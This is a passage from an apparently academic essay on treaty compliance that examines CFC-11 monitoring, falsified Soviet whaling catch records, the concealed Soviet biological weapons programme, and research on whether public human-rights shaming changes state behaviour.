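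The scientific attribution to eastern China appeared in May 2019, but inspections had begun in 2018, so it cannot have started the crackdown, though it could have kept up the pressure. Eastern China accounted for only 60 ± 30 percent of the fall in global emissions, so some of the decline may have occurred in places that nobody had named. Producers there might also have come to fear exposure. Or foam makers abroad may have depended on Chinese supplies, since EIA's traders described how easily CFC-11 could be exported inside foam ingredients.

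Exposure can embarrass a government into enforcing a ban it has neglected, or it can show the government where to look. Only the first requires publicity. If the Chinese government mainly lacked information, EIA's list might have been just as useful kept confidential. If the government already knew roughly what was happening and had little interest in stopping it, the newspaper reports probably mattered more.

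Internal records could help separate these explanations. An order for a national inspection campaign dated before May 2018 would be evidence for domestic enforcement, while one that cited EIA's list but predated the press coverage would be evidence for private notice. Researchers could also compare factories that EIA reported only to the government with those that journalists named, and with similar factories that nobody had reported. If all three groups stopped at the same time, naming individual factories probably made little difference, although publicity about the country as a whole might still have mattered.

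The case is weaker evidence against private dialogue than it first appears. The rule was clear and China had considerable ability to enforce it, but no long private exchange had failed before the publicity began. The failure of self-reporting is much clearer, because the production went undeclared for years.

### Air monitoring as a check on declarations

Because air crosses borders, a state can't prevent its neighbours from measuring its emissions. The two stations that located the CFC-11 emissions were outside China and did not need its cooperation. Such stations make a breach more likely to be detected, which gives states more reason to confess, but only for gases and regions that scientists measure.

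Detection was also slow. Emissions began to rise around 2013, but scientists did not publish the global increase until 2018 or trace much of it to eastern China until 2019. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* cites an estimate of 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of unexpected emissions in 2012–2019, and more CFC-11 remains in foam that will leak for decades. Monitoring stations closer to the source would have shortened the search. Ray Weiss, one of the scientists who run the measurement network, said in a 2021 University of Bristol press release that the parties were expanding coverage because of these findings.

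Some of the money for this came in 2026, when the Multilateral Fund's executive committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to keep three other planned stations running, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The committee also approved the World Meteorological Organization as one of the agencies that can carry out the Fund's projects. How useful the stations are for checking declarations will depend partly on whether the host governments can withhold unwelcome data.

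More monitoring stations will not always settle whether a state has broken the treaty. For example, the Protocol bans most uses of carbon tetrachloride but still allows factories to turn it into other chemicals. Lunt and colleagues (2018), in *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*, estimated that the region emitted an average of 16,000 tonnes a year (range 9,000–24,000) in 2009–2016. They found no decline in eastern China despite the 2010 ban. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that area's later emissions at 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year, based on about 12,000 air samples. Some of these emissions could be leakage from lawful production.

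The same difficulty arises with HFC-23, the by-product that came up at the Kigali meeting. Global emissions were 16,500 ± 800 tonnes in 2020, about eight times what scientists expected from the measures that governments and companies had announced. States must destroy HFC-23 only "to the extent practicable", so high emissions may reflect a breach or a loose reading of that phrase. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* covers a chemical that, like CFC-11, is used to blow foam, but developing countries have until 2030 to finish phasing it out, so the rise may not reflect a breach. CFC-11 was easier because old stocks were almost the only legitimate source of emissions, and scientists could estimate how much those stocks should leak.

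## False declarations: Soviet whaling and biological weapons

Unlike the Chinese government, which may not have known how much CFC-11 its factories were making, the Soviet government knew how many whales its fleets were killing. It counted them, and for about 25 years it reported different numbers abroad. It also ran a secret biological weapons programme while assuring other states that it had no such weapons. The treaties on whaling and biological weapons both depended on what each state said about itself.

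### Two sets of catch records

The 1946 whaling convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set catch limits and seasons and banned the killing of some species, undersized animals, calves and nursing mothers. Whalers had to report the species, sex, length and location of their catches to a central statistics bureau. From 1948 the Soviet fleets ignored most of these rules. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that the Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales and reported almost 180,000 fewer. Their totals for some of the species are:

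| Ocean | Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Antarctic | Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Antarctic | Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Antarctic | Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Antarctic | Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic | Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| North Pacific | Sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| North Pacific | Sei | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| North Pacific | Right | 11 | 681 |

The fleets reported more fin and sei whales in some waters than they had caught. Across all species, they left out about 190,000 whales and invented about 13,000. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2013), in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, conclude that the fleets invented some catches to hide illegal ones. Ivashchenko and Clapham were less certain of the motive. The whalers may have needed catch figures that matched the oil and meat they had produced.

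The fleets also hunted in prohibited areas and out of season. Clapham and Ivashchenko, in *A Whale of a Deception*, describe a fleet that spent two weeks whaling across the north-western Indian Ocean from Oman to the Gulf of Kutch, where almost all its catches were illegal. When other whalers noticed Soviet ships arriving early in the Antarctic and leaving late, Soviet officials said the ships had stopped in the tropics to train their harpooners.

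The true figures went into production reports, scientific reports and the reports of state inspectors who sailed with the fleets. All were secret, and disclosing them was a crime. The reports described violations frankly. Scientists on one fleet wrote that, according to data presented at a 1961 meeting in Moscow, 60 percent of Soviet fleets' whale kills in the Antarctic broke the rules.

Some Soviet biologists kept copies of this material, and *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) credits them with most of the later corrections. Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who had advised President Yeltsin, made the public admission. He told an audience of 1,500 scientists about the illegal whaling, an announcement that the foreword to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, calls "a national confession". He published an account in 1994. By then Russia had little to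 lose by confessing, because Soviet whaling had ended in 1987 and the government responsible for it no longer existed.

### Production plans that required illegal catches

Soviet planners set each fleet an output target without regard to how many whales were left. Crews who met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary, and planners often set the next year's target at whatever the fleet had just achieved. In 1966, the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet caught 6,006 whales, 73 percent of them against the rules, and still missed its target. The next year, Moscow pressed the same fleet to catch more baleen whales for the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. Its crews found few elsewhere, so they killed 126 right whales in the Sea of Okhotsk, although the convention had protected the species from the start.

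Ivashchenko and Clapham quote a 1968 report by the fleet's inspectors, who had received two telegrams from Moscow at the same time. In one, a deputy fisheries minister called killing undersized whales unacceptable. The other suggested that the fleet produce 12,000 tons more than its plan required. The inspectors gave the captains their strictest warnings, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. Later in the season, the fleet resumed killing undersized and nursing whales because it could not otherwise meet its target.

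The managerial school's usual causes do not explain this well. The size limits were clear, and the inspectors could measure whales. There were too few legal whales for the fleets to meet their plans, but the government had written those plans. This fits Downs's point that capacity is partly a choice.

### How false figures misled the other parties

In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. These false reports led the IWC to believe that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females. This increased the pressure on females, which the illegal hunting had already depleted.

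The damage to humpbacks was faster. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 in the Antarctic in two seasons between 1959 and 1961. Populations off eastern Australia and in Oceania collapsed, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales. In 1963, three scientists whom the IWC had asked to assess Antarctic stocks reported a very sharp rise in humpback deaths, which only large illegal catches could plausibly explain.

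The same scientists had already noticed that the Soviet data lacked a pattern seen in other countries' data. Other countries' whalers were catching fewer whales for the same effort, and the whales were getting shorter, as one would expect when stocks decline. One of the three scientists, Sidney Holt, recalled a Soviet captain advising him not to "waste too much time" on the Soviet figures. The group left most of the Soviet catch and effort data out of its analysis. This kept invented trends out of the estimates, but nobody could add the whales that the Soviet Union had not reported.

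Fabricated data was only one reason the IWC failed to protect whales. The commission repeatedly set catch limits above its scientists' advice, and the Netherlands, Norway and Japan all resisted cuts. It also counted catches in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales, so a fleet could fill its share with whichever species it liked. But the deception also undermined the limits that the parties agreed on. In 1962 the Soviet Union accepted a 20 percent share of the Antarctic catch, but it took 34 percent in the 1962–63 season.

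### Why nobody accused the Soviet Union

Other whaling nations had suspected Soviet cheating since the early 1950s. H. K. Salvesen, who owned a British whaling company, tried to organize a boycott of the IWC's 1954 meeting in Moscow. Norwegian whalers discussed the problem in 1960 but did not raise it at the IWC, because they feared the Soviet Union would withdraw from its agreements. The IWC had a procedure for states to report their own infractions, but none for reporting another state's. Apparently no one guessed how large the illegal catch was. The case therefore shows that self-reporting can fail completely, but not whether public naming would have worked better.

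Norway proposed the obvious remedy, independent observers, in 1954, but the IWC did not put them on the fleets until 1972. In the meantime, Soviet delegates said that talks were pointless while some whaling nations remained outside the convention. Later they insisted on renegotiating national quotas first, and said that observers on their ships should come from communist countries. Japan also helped delay the scheme.

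The largest illegal catches stopped when the observers arrived, but some cheating continued. Soviet fleets carried Japanese observers and Japanese fleets carried Soviet ones, at a time when the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and let them pass. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how crews deceived others. When a catcher boat's crew killed a protected whale, they radioed ahead, and the factory ship's crew kept the observer elsewhere for the half-hour they needed to cut up the whale. The crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year.

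### Biological weapons: denials and a civilian cover

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange some information each year, as a political commitment rather than a legal duty. The Soviet Union maintained that it had never had biological weapons, but it was developing them in Biopreparat, an organization it had founded in 1973 and presented as civilian.

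In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States accused it of concealing work on weapons, but some American scientists were unconvinced. According to the National Security Archive, the biologist Matthew Meselson doubted the intelligence sources, which were mostly second-hand. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had seen nothing extraordinary. Other scientists thought an accident might have come from defensive research. The United States had made its accusation publicly without enough evidence, and the Soviet Union could keep to its story.

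Private questions were no more effective at first. A US State Department cable (1989) records that Moscow described the location of a Sverdlovsk facility in August 1988 and corrected its description that December. Moscow also asked for more information about laboratories working under contract to the US Defense Department.

### The private protest of 1990

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain shared his account with the United States, but neither country made it public. President Bush did not raise it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December.

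*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal Soviet papers from the following months, which let us compare what Soviet leaders told the West in private with what they told one another. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and saying that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had claimed, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew its wording.

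On 14 May the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman considers the letter highly selective, and concludes that officials were lying to their own president as well as to other states. The US secretary of state, James Baker, handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper about the programme during a car journey that month and another in July. Bush spoke to Gorbachev about it privately at Camp David. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's reply, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and offered visits to the sites that the Americans had named.

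As long as the United States and Britain kept the matter quiet, being found out did Moscow little harm, while a confession would have endangered the programme and exposed years of lies. Other conditions seemed to favour private candour. The accusers were well informed, had told almost no one, and had raised the matter with the top of the government. Pasechnik's defection had also made detection close to certain, which favours confession in Kaplow and Shavell's model. A threat to publish might have changed Moscow's calculation, but the American and British governments had reasons to hold back, since they were negotiating with Gorbachev over the future of Germany and his power at home was fading.

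### From the first visits to Yeltsin's admission

A British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides had first negotiated over the length of each visit, the size of the team and vaccinations, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Koltsova, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that milling machines were for grinding salt. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part on the Soviet side, later defected and confirmed the deception.

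In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, President Yeltsin admitted that it had violated the convention and ordered the work to stop. Russia also filed a form with the United Nations on its past programme, as part of a voluntary exchange that the parties had expanded the year before. Kelly thought the form asked for too little. It covered research and development since 1946, which was not enough for anyone to judge the size of a programme or whether it had ended. The Spectator (1993) reported signs that people inside the programme were disobeying Yeltsin's order.

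Further information from a defector led Britain and the United States to protest again in August 1992. In September they and Russia issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said that it had ended offensive research and dismantled its production lines. It promised to clarify its declaration form and to accept visits to non-military biological sites. The three governments published the statement but kept the exchanges behind it secret. In January 1993 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the government had no plans to publish them (Hansard 1993).

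### How the visits broke down

The process began with an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. British and American officials came to observe it in November 1992, but in practice they asked the questions while the Russian academics running the inquiry watched. The academics then concluded that nothing improper was happening at the institute.

The British and American team made four more visits in late 1993 and early 1994, including a return to the institute at Obolensk. At the three new sites, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, it found evidence of work since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. But two of the sites shared their grounds with other suspect organizations, which Russia would let the team see only if it gave up visits elsewhere.

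Russia demanded return visits, which turned the process from an investigation into an exchange. Its inspectors went to two Pfizer sites in the United States, where Vice-President Gore had to intervene before the company would let them in. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft protocol for verifying the convention. In April 1994 the British and Americans gave Russia confidential accounts of their own past weapons programmes, hoping for a similar account in return. Russia's presentation that October fell well short of what they expected. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state, who did not reply, and the process ended.

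### What private pressure achieved

Through the private approach, outsiders visited seven secret institutes, one of them twice, and confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they saw. Kelly also credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission and with the dismantling of some equipment at Obolensk. He is less sure that it led other plants to change their work, because the Russian economy was collapsing and some institutes needed new customers. The process never gave outsiders access to the military laboratories at the centre of the programme or produced a full account of what the Soviet Union had made.

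It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to privacy. Secrecy made it easy for the American and British governments to let the matter drop when they had more urgent business with Russia, since few people outside knew what Russia had withheld. But inspectors from hostile governments would probably not have entered these institutes if the United States had first made the matter public. Kelly also saw a use for confidentiality, since a state can describe its old weapons in a closed meeting without teaching others how to make them, though this helps only if the state is willing to describe them.

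The United States also gained some access by funding former weapons institutes. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Highlights Downside of Helping ex-Soviet BW Centres* (2000) describes an American programme that had spent $20 million since 1994 on moving such institutes to civilian work. Russia generally let the United States into the institutes in the programme, but these were again non-military. American auditors warned that the money might keep dangerous expertise together.

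At a conference of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention in November 2001, the American official John Bolton publicly accused several states of violating it and said that his government would contact others privately. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that Iran, Iraq and Libya angrily rejected the charges. When the United States then sought tough language on non-compliance, states that it had not accused also resisted. Some feared that acknowledging secret programmes would weaken the convention if nobody acted against them.

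### Signs of an invented declaration

Physical evidence gave the clearest warnings. Scientists had fired numbered metal tags into whales to track them, and Soviet fleets returned two tags from humpbacks and reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. One such report could have been a clerical error, but two that both recorded a humpback as a legal catch deserved an inquiry, and none was held. Pasechnik and Alibek provided a different kind of independent evidence, as did the air samples in the CFC-11 case.

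Equipment that does not fit its stated purpose is another warning sign. The Soviet Union expanded from two Antarctic fleets to four, although two could easily have caught its quota. Other countries seem to have attributed this to Soviet economic inefficiency. At Berdsk and the other biological sites, the buildings were far more secure than the declared work required. This kind of evidence is rarely decisive, because an inefficient state may build more than it needs.

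Statistical checks can help detect false declarations when there are many individual records. In 1964 the IWC's scientists pointed out that suspiciously many whales were reported at or just above the minimum legal length. Comparing the records of fleets that hunted in the same waters is more powerful. PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* reports that Ivashchenko and Clapham compared the lengths of sperm whales in the true Soviet records, which had been kept secret, with those that Japanese fleets had declared, and concluded that the Japanese data were also false.

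Benford's law, a common test for financial fraud, would have been less useful. It predicts that in many collections of numbers spanning several orders of magnitude, the share beginning with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent start with 1 and under 5 percent with 9. Invented numbers often don't fit this pattern. But adult sperm whales are mostly between 30 and 60 feet long, so nearly all genuine measurements start with 3, 4 or 5. There are too few national totals for the test to be useful there either. In Ivashchenko and Clapham's full list by species and ocean, 9 of the 20 non-zero reported totals start with 1, as do 10 of the 21 true ones.

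None of these signs shows why a figure is wrong. Honest mistakes can harm the state that makes them, as when Zambia counted refrigerants twice and appeared to have broken a limit it had kept. States that lack capacity tend to leave gaps, as Somalia did when import records were missing, and may ask for help filling them. A deceitful state may well file on time and in full. Its errors tend to bring its figures closer to what the treaty allows, but they need not all be in the same direction, as the invented fin whales show. The best evidence of deceit is a second, more accurate set of records, which outsiders seldom see until a government falls or an official defects. Without such records, the reason for an error can remain unclear for years, as it did with Syria's incomplete chemical declaration.

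A committee that hears a state in private often has to decide how to treat the state before knowing which of these explanations is true. Confidentiality makes it easier for an official to admit a typing error or a missing laboratory, and the committee risks little by offering it if the official also hands over the original documents. The Soviet whaling delegation could not have handed over its documents without exposing the fraud. A committee can therefore keep a state's explanation from the public and still insist on checking it, by asking for ships' logs, customs papers or a visit at short notice. If the state refuses, the committee has a reason to stop relying on the declaration, although refusal does not prove deceit, since the papers may contain real commercial or military secrets.

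## Public shaming over human rights: what the studies found

The United States and Britain raised the Soviet biological weapons programme in private and kept their evidence out of the press. In human rights cases, campaigners, journalists and governments have usually accused states publicly instead. They often have few other means of pressure, because other states seldom have a reason to retaliate when a government mistreats its own citizens. Public accusations are numerous enough for researchers to compare governments statistically. Most of the studies measure how governments behaved after public criticism, or how audiences reacted to it. They are therefore better evidence on whether exposure changes conduct than on whether confidentiality makes states more candid.

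### What governments did after public criticism

Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, studied 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3 by how many of three sources criticized it in a given year. The sources were Amnesty International's reports and press releases, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She compared these scores with two kinds of abuse in the following year. The measure of political terror, which covers killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, ran from 0 to 8. The measure of political rights abuses, such as rigged elections, ran from 0 to 6.

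In the main comparison, each additional source of criticism was associated with 0.055 points more terror and 0.019 points fewer political rights abuses, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Separating the types of terror and looking further ahead revealed clearer patterns. Each additional source was associated with 0.047 points more torture on a scale from 0 to 2, 0.07 points fewer political rights abuses after three years, and about 0.2 points more terror after five. Neither of the longer-term changes was large, since going from no critics to all three would mean about 0.2 points fewer political rights abuses and 0.6 points more terror.

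Hafner-Burton offered two explanations for the contrast. A government may find it easier to pass an election law than to control its police. Or it may use terror to cancel out a reform, for example by holding an election to satisfy foreign critics and then having opposition voters beaten. The first explanation is the kind the managerial school gives, and the second is closer to the enforcement school's.

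She found both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, answered his critics with a video and a book that blamed Nigeria's bad image on foreign propaganda. He also held local elections while terrorizing citizens to keep them from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, opened inquiries into past abuses and began to restructure the police, but ethnic and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few months. Anyone who looked only at whether Nigeria held elections would have credited Abacha with an improvement too.

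Public criticism was associated with fewer political rights abuses only in countries that had not ratified the relevant UN treaty, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to enforce treaties through publicity. In those countries, each additional source of criticism was associated with a 0.075-point decrease in abuses. Democracies did not respond better than other states. Ratifying a treaty apparently did not make governments more sensitive to criticism for breaking it, perhaps because some had ratified instead of reforming.

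### The selection problem

Critics do not choose their targets at random, so a simple correlation can misstate the effect of shaming. If the worst abusers attract the most criticism, shaming will look less useful than it is. Suppose a government with a terror score of 5 is preparing a crackdown that would raise it to 8. Critics see the danger and condemn the government, and the score reaches only 7. It has risen by 2 points after the shaming, but would have risen by 3 without it. Shaming may also look more useful than it is, if critics react to an unusually violent year that a calmer one would have followed anyway.

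Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this by comparing countries with similar recent levels of abuse, wealth, population and democracy, and by accounting for wars. These controls help account for a government's history of violence, but not for a crackdown it is still planning. She also looked for factors that attract criticism without affecting repression, and used only the part of the criticism that these factors predicted. For terror, she chose the size of a country's armed forces and how often it failed to vote in the UN General Assembly. For political rights, she added American military aid and development aid.

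With this method, each additional source of criticism was associated with 0.123 points fewer political rights abuses, a result of borderline statistical significance. It was also associated with 0.166 points more terror, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hafner-Burton advised particular caution about the terror model, in which the chosen factors predicted criticism poorly. The method also assumes that these factors affect repression only through criticism, but a large army could well affect repression directly.

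Factors other than severity also affect which countries are criticized. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible terror score, but only three of them were among the ten that Amnesty criticized most, a group that also included the United States and the United Kingdom. Publicity may also affect the measurements, because it can reveal abuses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The terror scores came from the US State Department's annual reports, and Hafner-Burton accepted that reporting problems might explain some of her findings.

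### Local groups, outside governments and mass killing

Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, asked whether the effect of criticism by campaign groups depends on who else joins in. According to OpenGlobalRights' summary of the study, also titled *Shaming and blaming*, they used Reuters news reports to record who did what to whom, such as Human Rights Watch making a demand of the Macedonian government on a particular day. The sample covered about 130 states from 1992 to 2004.

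Criticism by international campaign groups alone did not improve a state's record on killing, torture and similar abuses. The record improved where the state also had many local human rights groups, or where other governments, international organizations or individuals abroad added their criticism. All these pressures together had the largest effect. The added criticism from abroad mattered more than the local groups, and could work even in a state without them.

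This seems to conflict with Hafner-Burton's finding that terror did not fall even when Amnesty, the press and the UN all criticized the same country. The periods and measures differ, which may explain part of the disagreement. Murdie and Davis also counted pressure from individual governments, which can use aid or trade to back their criticism. Selection could also make combined pressure look more effective than it is. Governments may join a campaign when the accused state already seems to be giving way, and local groups find it easier to operate where repression is milder.

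Matthew Krain's 2012 study of genocides and other mass political killings is more encouraging. He found that killing already under way tended to become less severe after public criticism. Krain compared only governments that were carrying out mass killing, which reduces the selection problem, though critics may still have concentrated on the worst cases. His result can fit with Hafner-Burton's if leaders usually direct mass killing, and so can order it to slow down, while torture in police stations may continue without orders.

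### Criticism from friends and from rivals

These studies mainly measure how much criticism a state receives. The UN's Universal Periodic Review lets researchers see which governments criticized which, how harshly, and how the criticized state responded. Since 2008, UN members have taken turns presenting a report on their own human rights record. Other governments then have 140 minutes in total to comment and make recommendations. The review is public, and the state must declare which recommendations it accepts. This process is separate from the periodic reports that states must submit to committees under individual human rights treaties.

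Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first twenty sessions and graded the severity of each from 1 to 3. Grade 1 covered praise and very mild requests, such as sharing good practices. Grade 2 covered general requests, and grade 3 covered demands for a change in behaviour. States accepted 96 percent of grade 1 recommendations, 84 percent of grade 2 and 56 percent of grade 3.

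They measured how friendly two governments were mainly by how similarly the two voted in the UN General Assembly. They also checked for military alliances, arms sales and aid. The table gives the estimated effect of three of these ties on acceptance, in percentage points, when the others stay the same.

| The critic's tie to the state under review | Severity of its recommendations | Acceptance of all recommendations | Acceptance of the most demanding |
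|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Votes more like it at the UN, by one standard deviation | −0.13 | +6 | +8 |
| Is its formal military ally | −0.04 | +1 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |
| Supplies it with arms | −0.03 (not significant) | +5 | +6 |

Friends were therefore gentler, but states accepted more of their recommendations. The comparison of acceptance rates controls for severity and for eight groups of issues, because states accept recommendations about women and children, for example, more readily than those about migration. It also controls for each government's habits, such as criticizing everyone harshly or rejecting most recommendations. Because governments choose whether to speak at all, Terman and Voeten ran a further test that accounted for this choice. In that test, similar voting and arms supplies were again associated with acceptance, but the results for aid were less consistent.

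The effects are moderate. If a state has a 56 percent chance of accepting an average critic's toughest demand, the chance would be roughly 64 percent for a critic whose voting record is one standard deviation closer to the state's own, and 48 percent for a critic one standard deviation further away. On this estimate, states are less likely to accept demands from their rivals but still accept many of them.

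Terman and Voeten's explanation starts from what a government risks by criticizing another. Criticizing a rival risks little, so the rival can dismiss it as politics, but a government that criticizes a partner puts trade, security or diplomatic support at risk, which suggests that it really cares about the abuse. The partner also has more to lose by ignoring the criticism. Governments do sometimes criticize their partners despite the risk, and the data include 1,454 recommendations of the harshest grade from military allies.

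Friends may also recommend what they know the state will accept. Speaking time is short, so states under review have an incentive to line up sympathetic governments, often by promising to return the favour. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke congratulated it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, while France avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. Some recommendations from friends may also be meant to help the state under review, and a three-point scale based partly on a recommendation's first verb would not always detect this. The result for arms suppliers is better evidence of leverage, since states accepted more of their recommendations even though those recommendations were not clearly milder.

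A state that accepts a recommendation has also only promised to act on it. Terman and Voeten cite a count by the monitoring group UPR Info, which found that after two and a half years states had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 percent of the others. But a government will naturally accept recommendations it already intends to carry out. Terman and Voeten did not claim to show that the review changed how governments treated people.

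Rivals may choose different subjects as well as harsher words. In a later analysis of the same reviews, Terman found that rivals are more likely to criticize each other on sensitive issues that threaten the accused government's standing and legitimacy. Governments presumably find these accusations among the hardest to accept from anyone.

### How a rival's criticism can help the accused government

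Terman's 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, extends the argument to politics inside the accused state. Aloisi (2024) explains in a review of the book that governments may condemn another state to stop the abuse, to win approval from their own voters or allies, or to damage the state's reputation. A government mainly pursuing one of the last two goals does not need the accused state to improve, and may even benefit if it behaves worse.

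Leaders of the accused state can present the criticism as an attack on the whole country. Citizens who might have objected to the abuse then see a choice between their own government and a foreign one. Leaders gain support by refusing to change and look weak if they give way. Terman told the University of Chicago that criticism from abroad increases nationalist feeling and hostility towards human rights advocacy.

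Uganda is one of Terman's main examples. In 2009 its parliament took up a bill to impose harsher punishments for homosexuality, and Western governments condemned it and suspended some aid. The bill became a symbol of independence, according to *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview with Terman published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. President Yoweri Museveni had apparently preferred a milder outcome, but in 2014 he signed the bill in front of the international press. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda thought Museveni signed it precisely because President Obama had threatened him in public.

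We cannot know from one journalist's judgement what Museveni would have done without the foreign criticism, and the bill had supporters before that criticism began. The case also doesn't fit a simple division between friends and rivals, since many of the critics were Uganda's partners and donors. Terman answers that for shaming to work, the accused state must also accept the rule. The Western governments thought they were pointing out a human rights violation, but many Ugandans did not accept that the right existed.

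Surveys can test the reaction at home more directly because researchers randomly choose who reads the criticism. Keen (2025), in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, reports that Terman's experiments in the United States found that Americans broadly supported international criticism over human rights unless it targeted their own country. Criticism of the United States made them less willing to campaign for the rights in question.

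The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones reports similar findings from China. He argues that the authorities often let citizens hear about foreign criticism when it comes from a geopolitical rival, and his experiments suggest that American criticism can make people more satisfied with their country's record. The government can therefore choose which accusations reach the public, and may prefer hostile ones that are easy to dismiss. Coverage in the Chinese press does not necessarily mean that a criticism has done any damage.

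Shaming does not always cause backlash. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) surveyed Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change and found that shaming by foreign countries increased support for keeping the agreement. Democrats responded more than Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from adversaries, which counts against Terman's theory. Climate policy may provoke less national feeling than an accusation of torture. An ally's leverage should also matter most to officials, who have to manage the relationship, and a public survey would not detect that effect.

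In *Makers and Shapers*, Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012) argue that people under repressive governments don't necessarily lose faith in their government's human rights record when abuses get worse, because they may not hear about them. Public criticism by human rights groups informs them. This can be consistent with the evidence of backlash, because people may find a rights group that reports a killing easier to believe than a rival government that condemns the whole country.

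### Denials and excuses

An accused government usually responds, and its response affects whether other states will punish it. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested several responses on about 2,800 Americans in September 2024. Participants read about an unnamed foreign country that might have invaded its neighbour, and about one that had reportedly jailed members of the opposition without charge. In each story, the government declined to comment or gave one of three replies. In the invasion story, it denied responsibility and blamed separatists, dismissed the rules on the use of force as obsolete, or admitted the attack but claimed self-defence against countries that harboured terrorists.

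The participants said how strongly they supported public condemnation, economic penalties, expulsion from an international body and help for the victims. Morse and Pratt combined these answers into one measure of willingness to punish. Compared with declining to comment, the denial reduced this measure by 0.16, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the excuse reduced it by 0.28. Attacking the rule itself had no clear effect. The denial made people less certain that the government was guilty, and the excuse made them less outraged by what it had done.

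Some participants also read a response from a UN expert body. When the experts said that physical evidence and witnesses confirmed the invasion, the denial no longer protected the government. When they said that fear of terrorism did not justify the attack, willingness to punish rose by only 0.1, so the excuse kept nearly two-thirds of its effect. A neutral body may therefore be better at establishing what happened than at persuading people that an excuse is not good enough. Reminding participants that critics had accused the UN of bias made no significant difference.

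Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 officials from foreign and defence ministries and similar agencies in several countries, and found much the same overall pattern. Excuses seemed to work better on officials from richer Western countries, and denials on those from Asia and Africa, but these differences could easily have arisen by chance. Only about 2 percent of the officials they contacted took part, and more than half of the final sample were American.

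The results are relevant to self-reporting because the excuse began with an admission. People were less willing to punish a government that admitted the act and gave a reason than one that said nothing. A believable excuse may therefore make confessing less damaging, even in public. Israel's wartime explanation for exceeding its refrigerant limit was an excuse of this kind. But an excuse can work just as well for a government that is lying about its reasons, and people reading a short story in a survey can't check whether the reasons are true. The government in the experiment also admitted the act only after it was accused.

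### When shaming has worked

Terman told CISAC that shaming is most likely to succeed when the accused state is a strong ally of the accuser and accepts the same rule. Her best-known example is Saudi Arabia's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The United States was reluctant to condemn Saudi Arabia, an important partner that threatened economic retaliation. After some American criticism, the Saudi government released several political dissidents. Aloisi recounts that Terman thinks the United States could have achieved more if it had kept up the pressure instead of recognizing the crown prince's immunity. The releases are modest evidence for her view, and nobody knows how the Saudi government would have reacted to a longer campaign.

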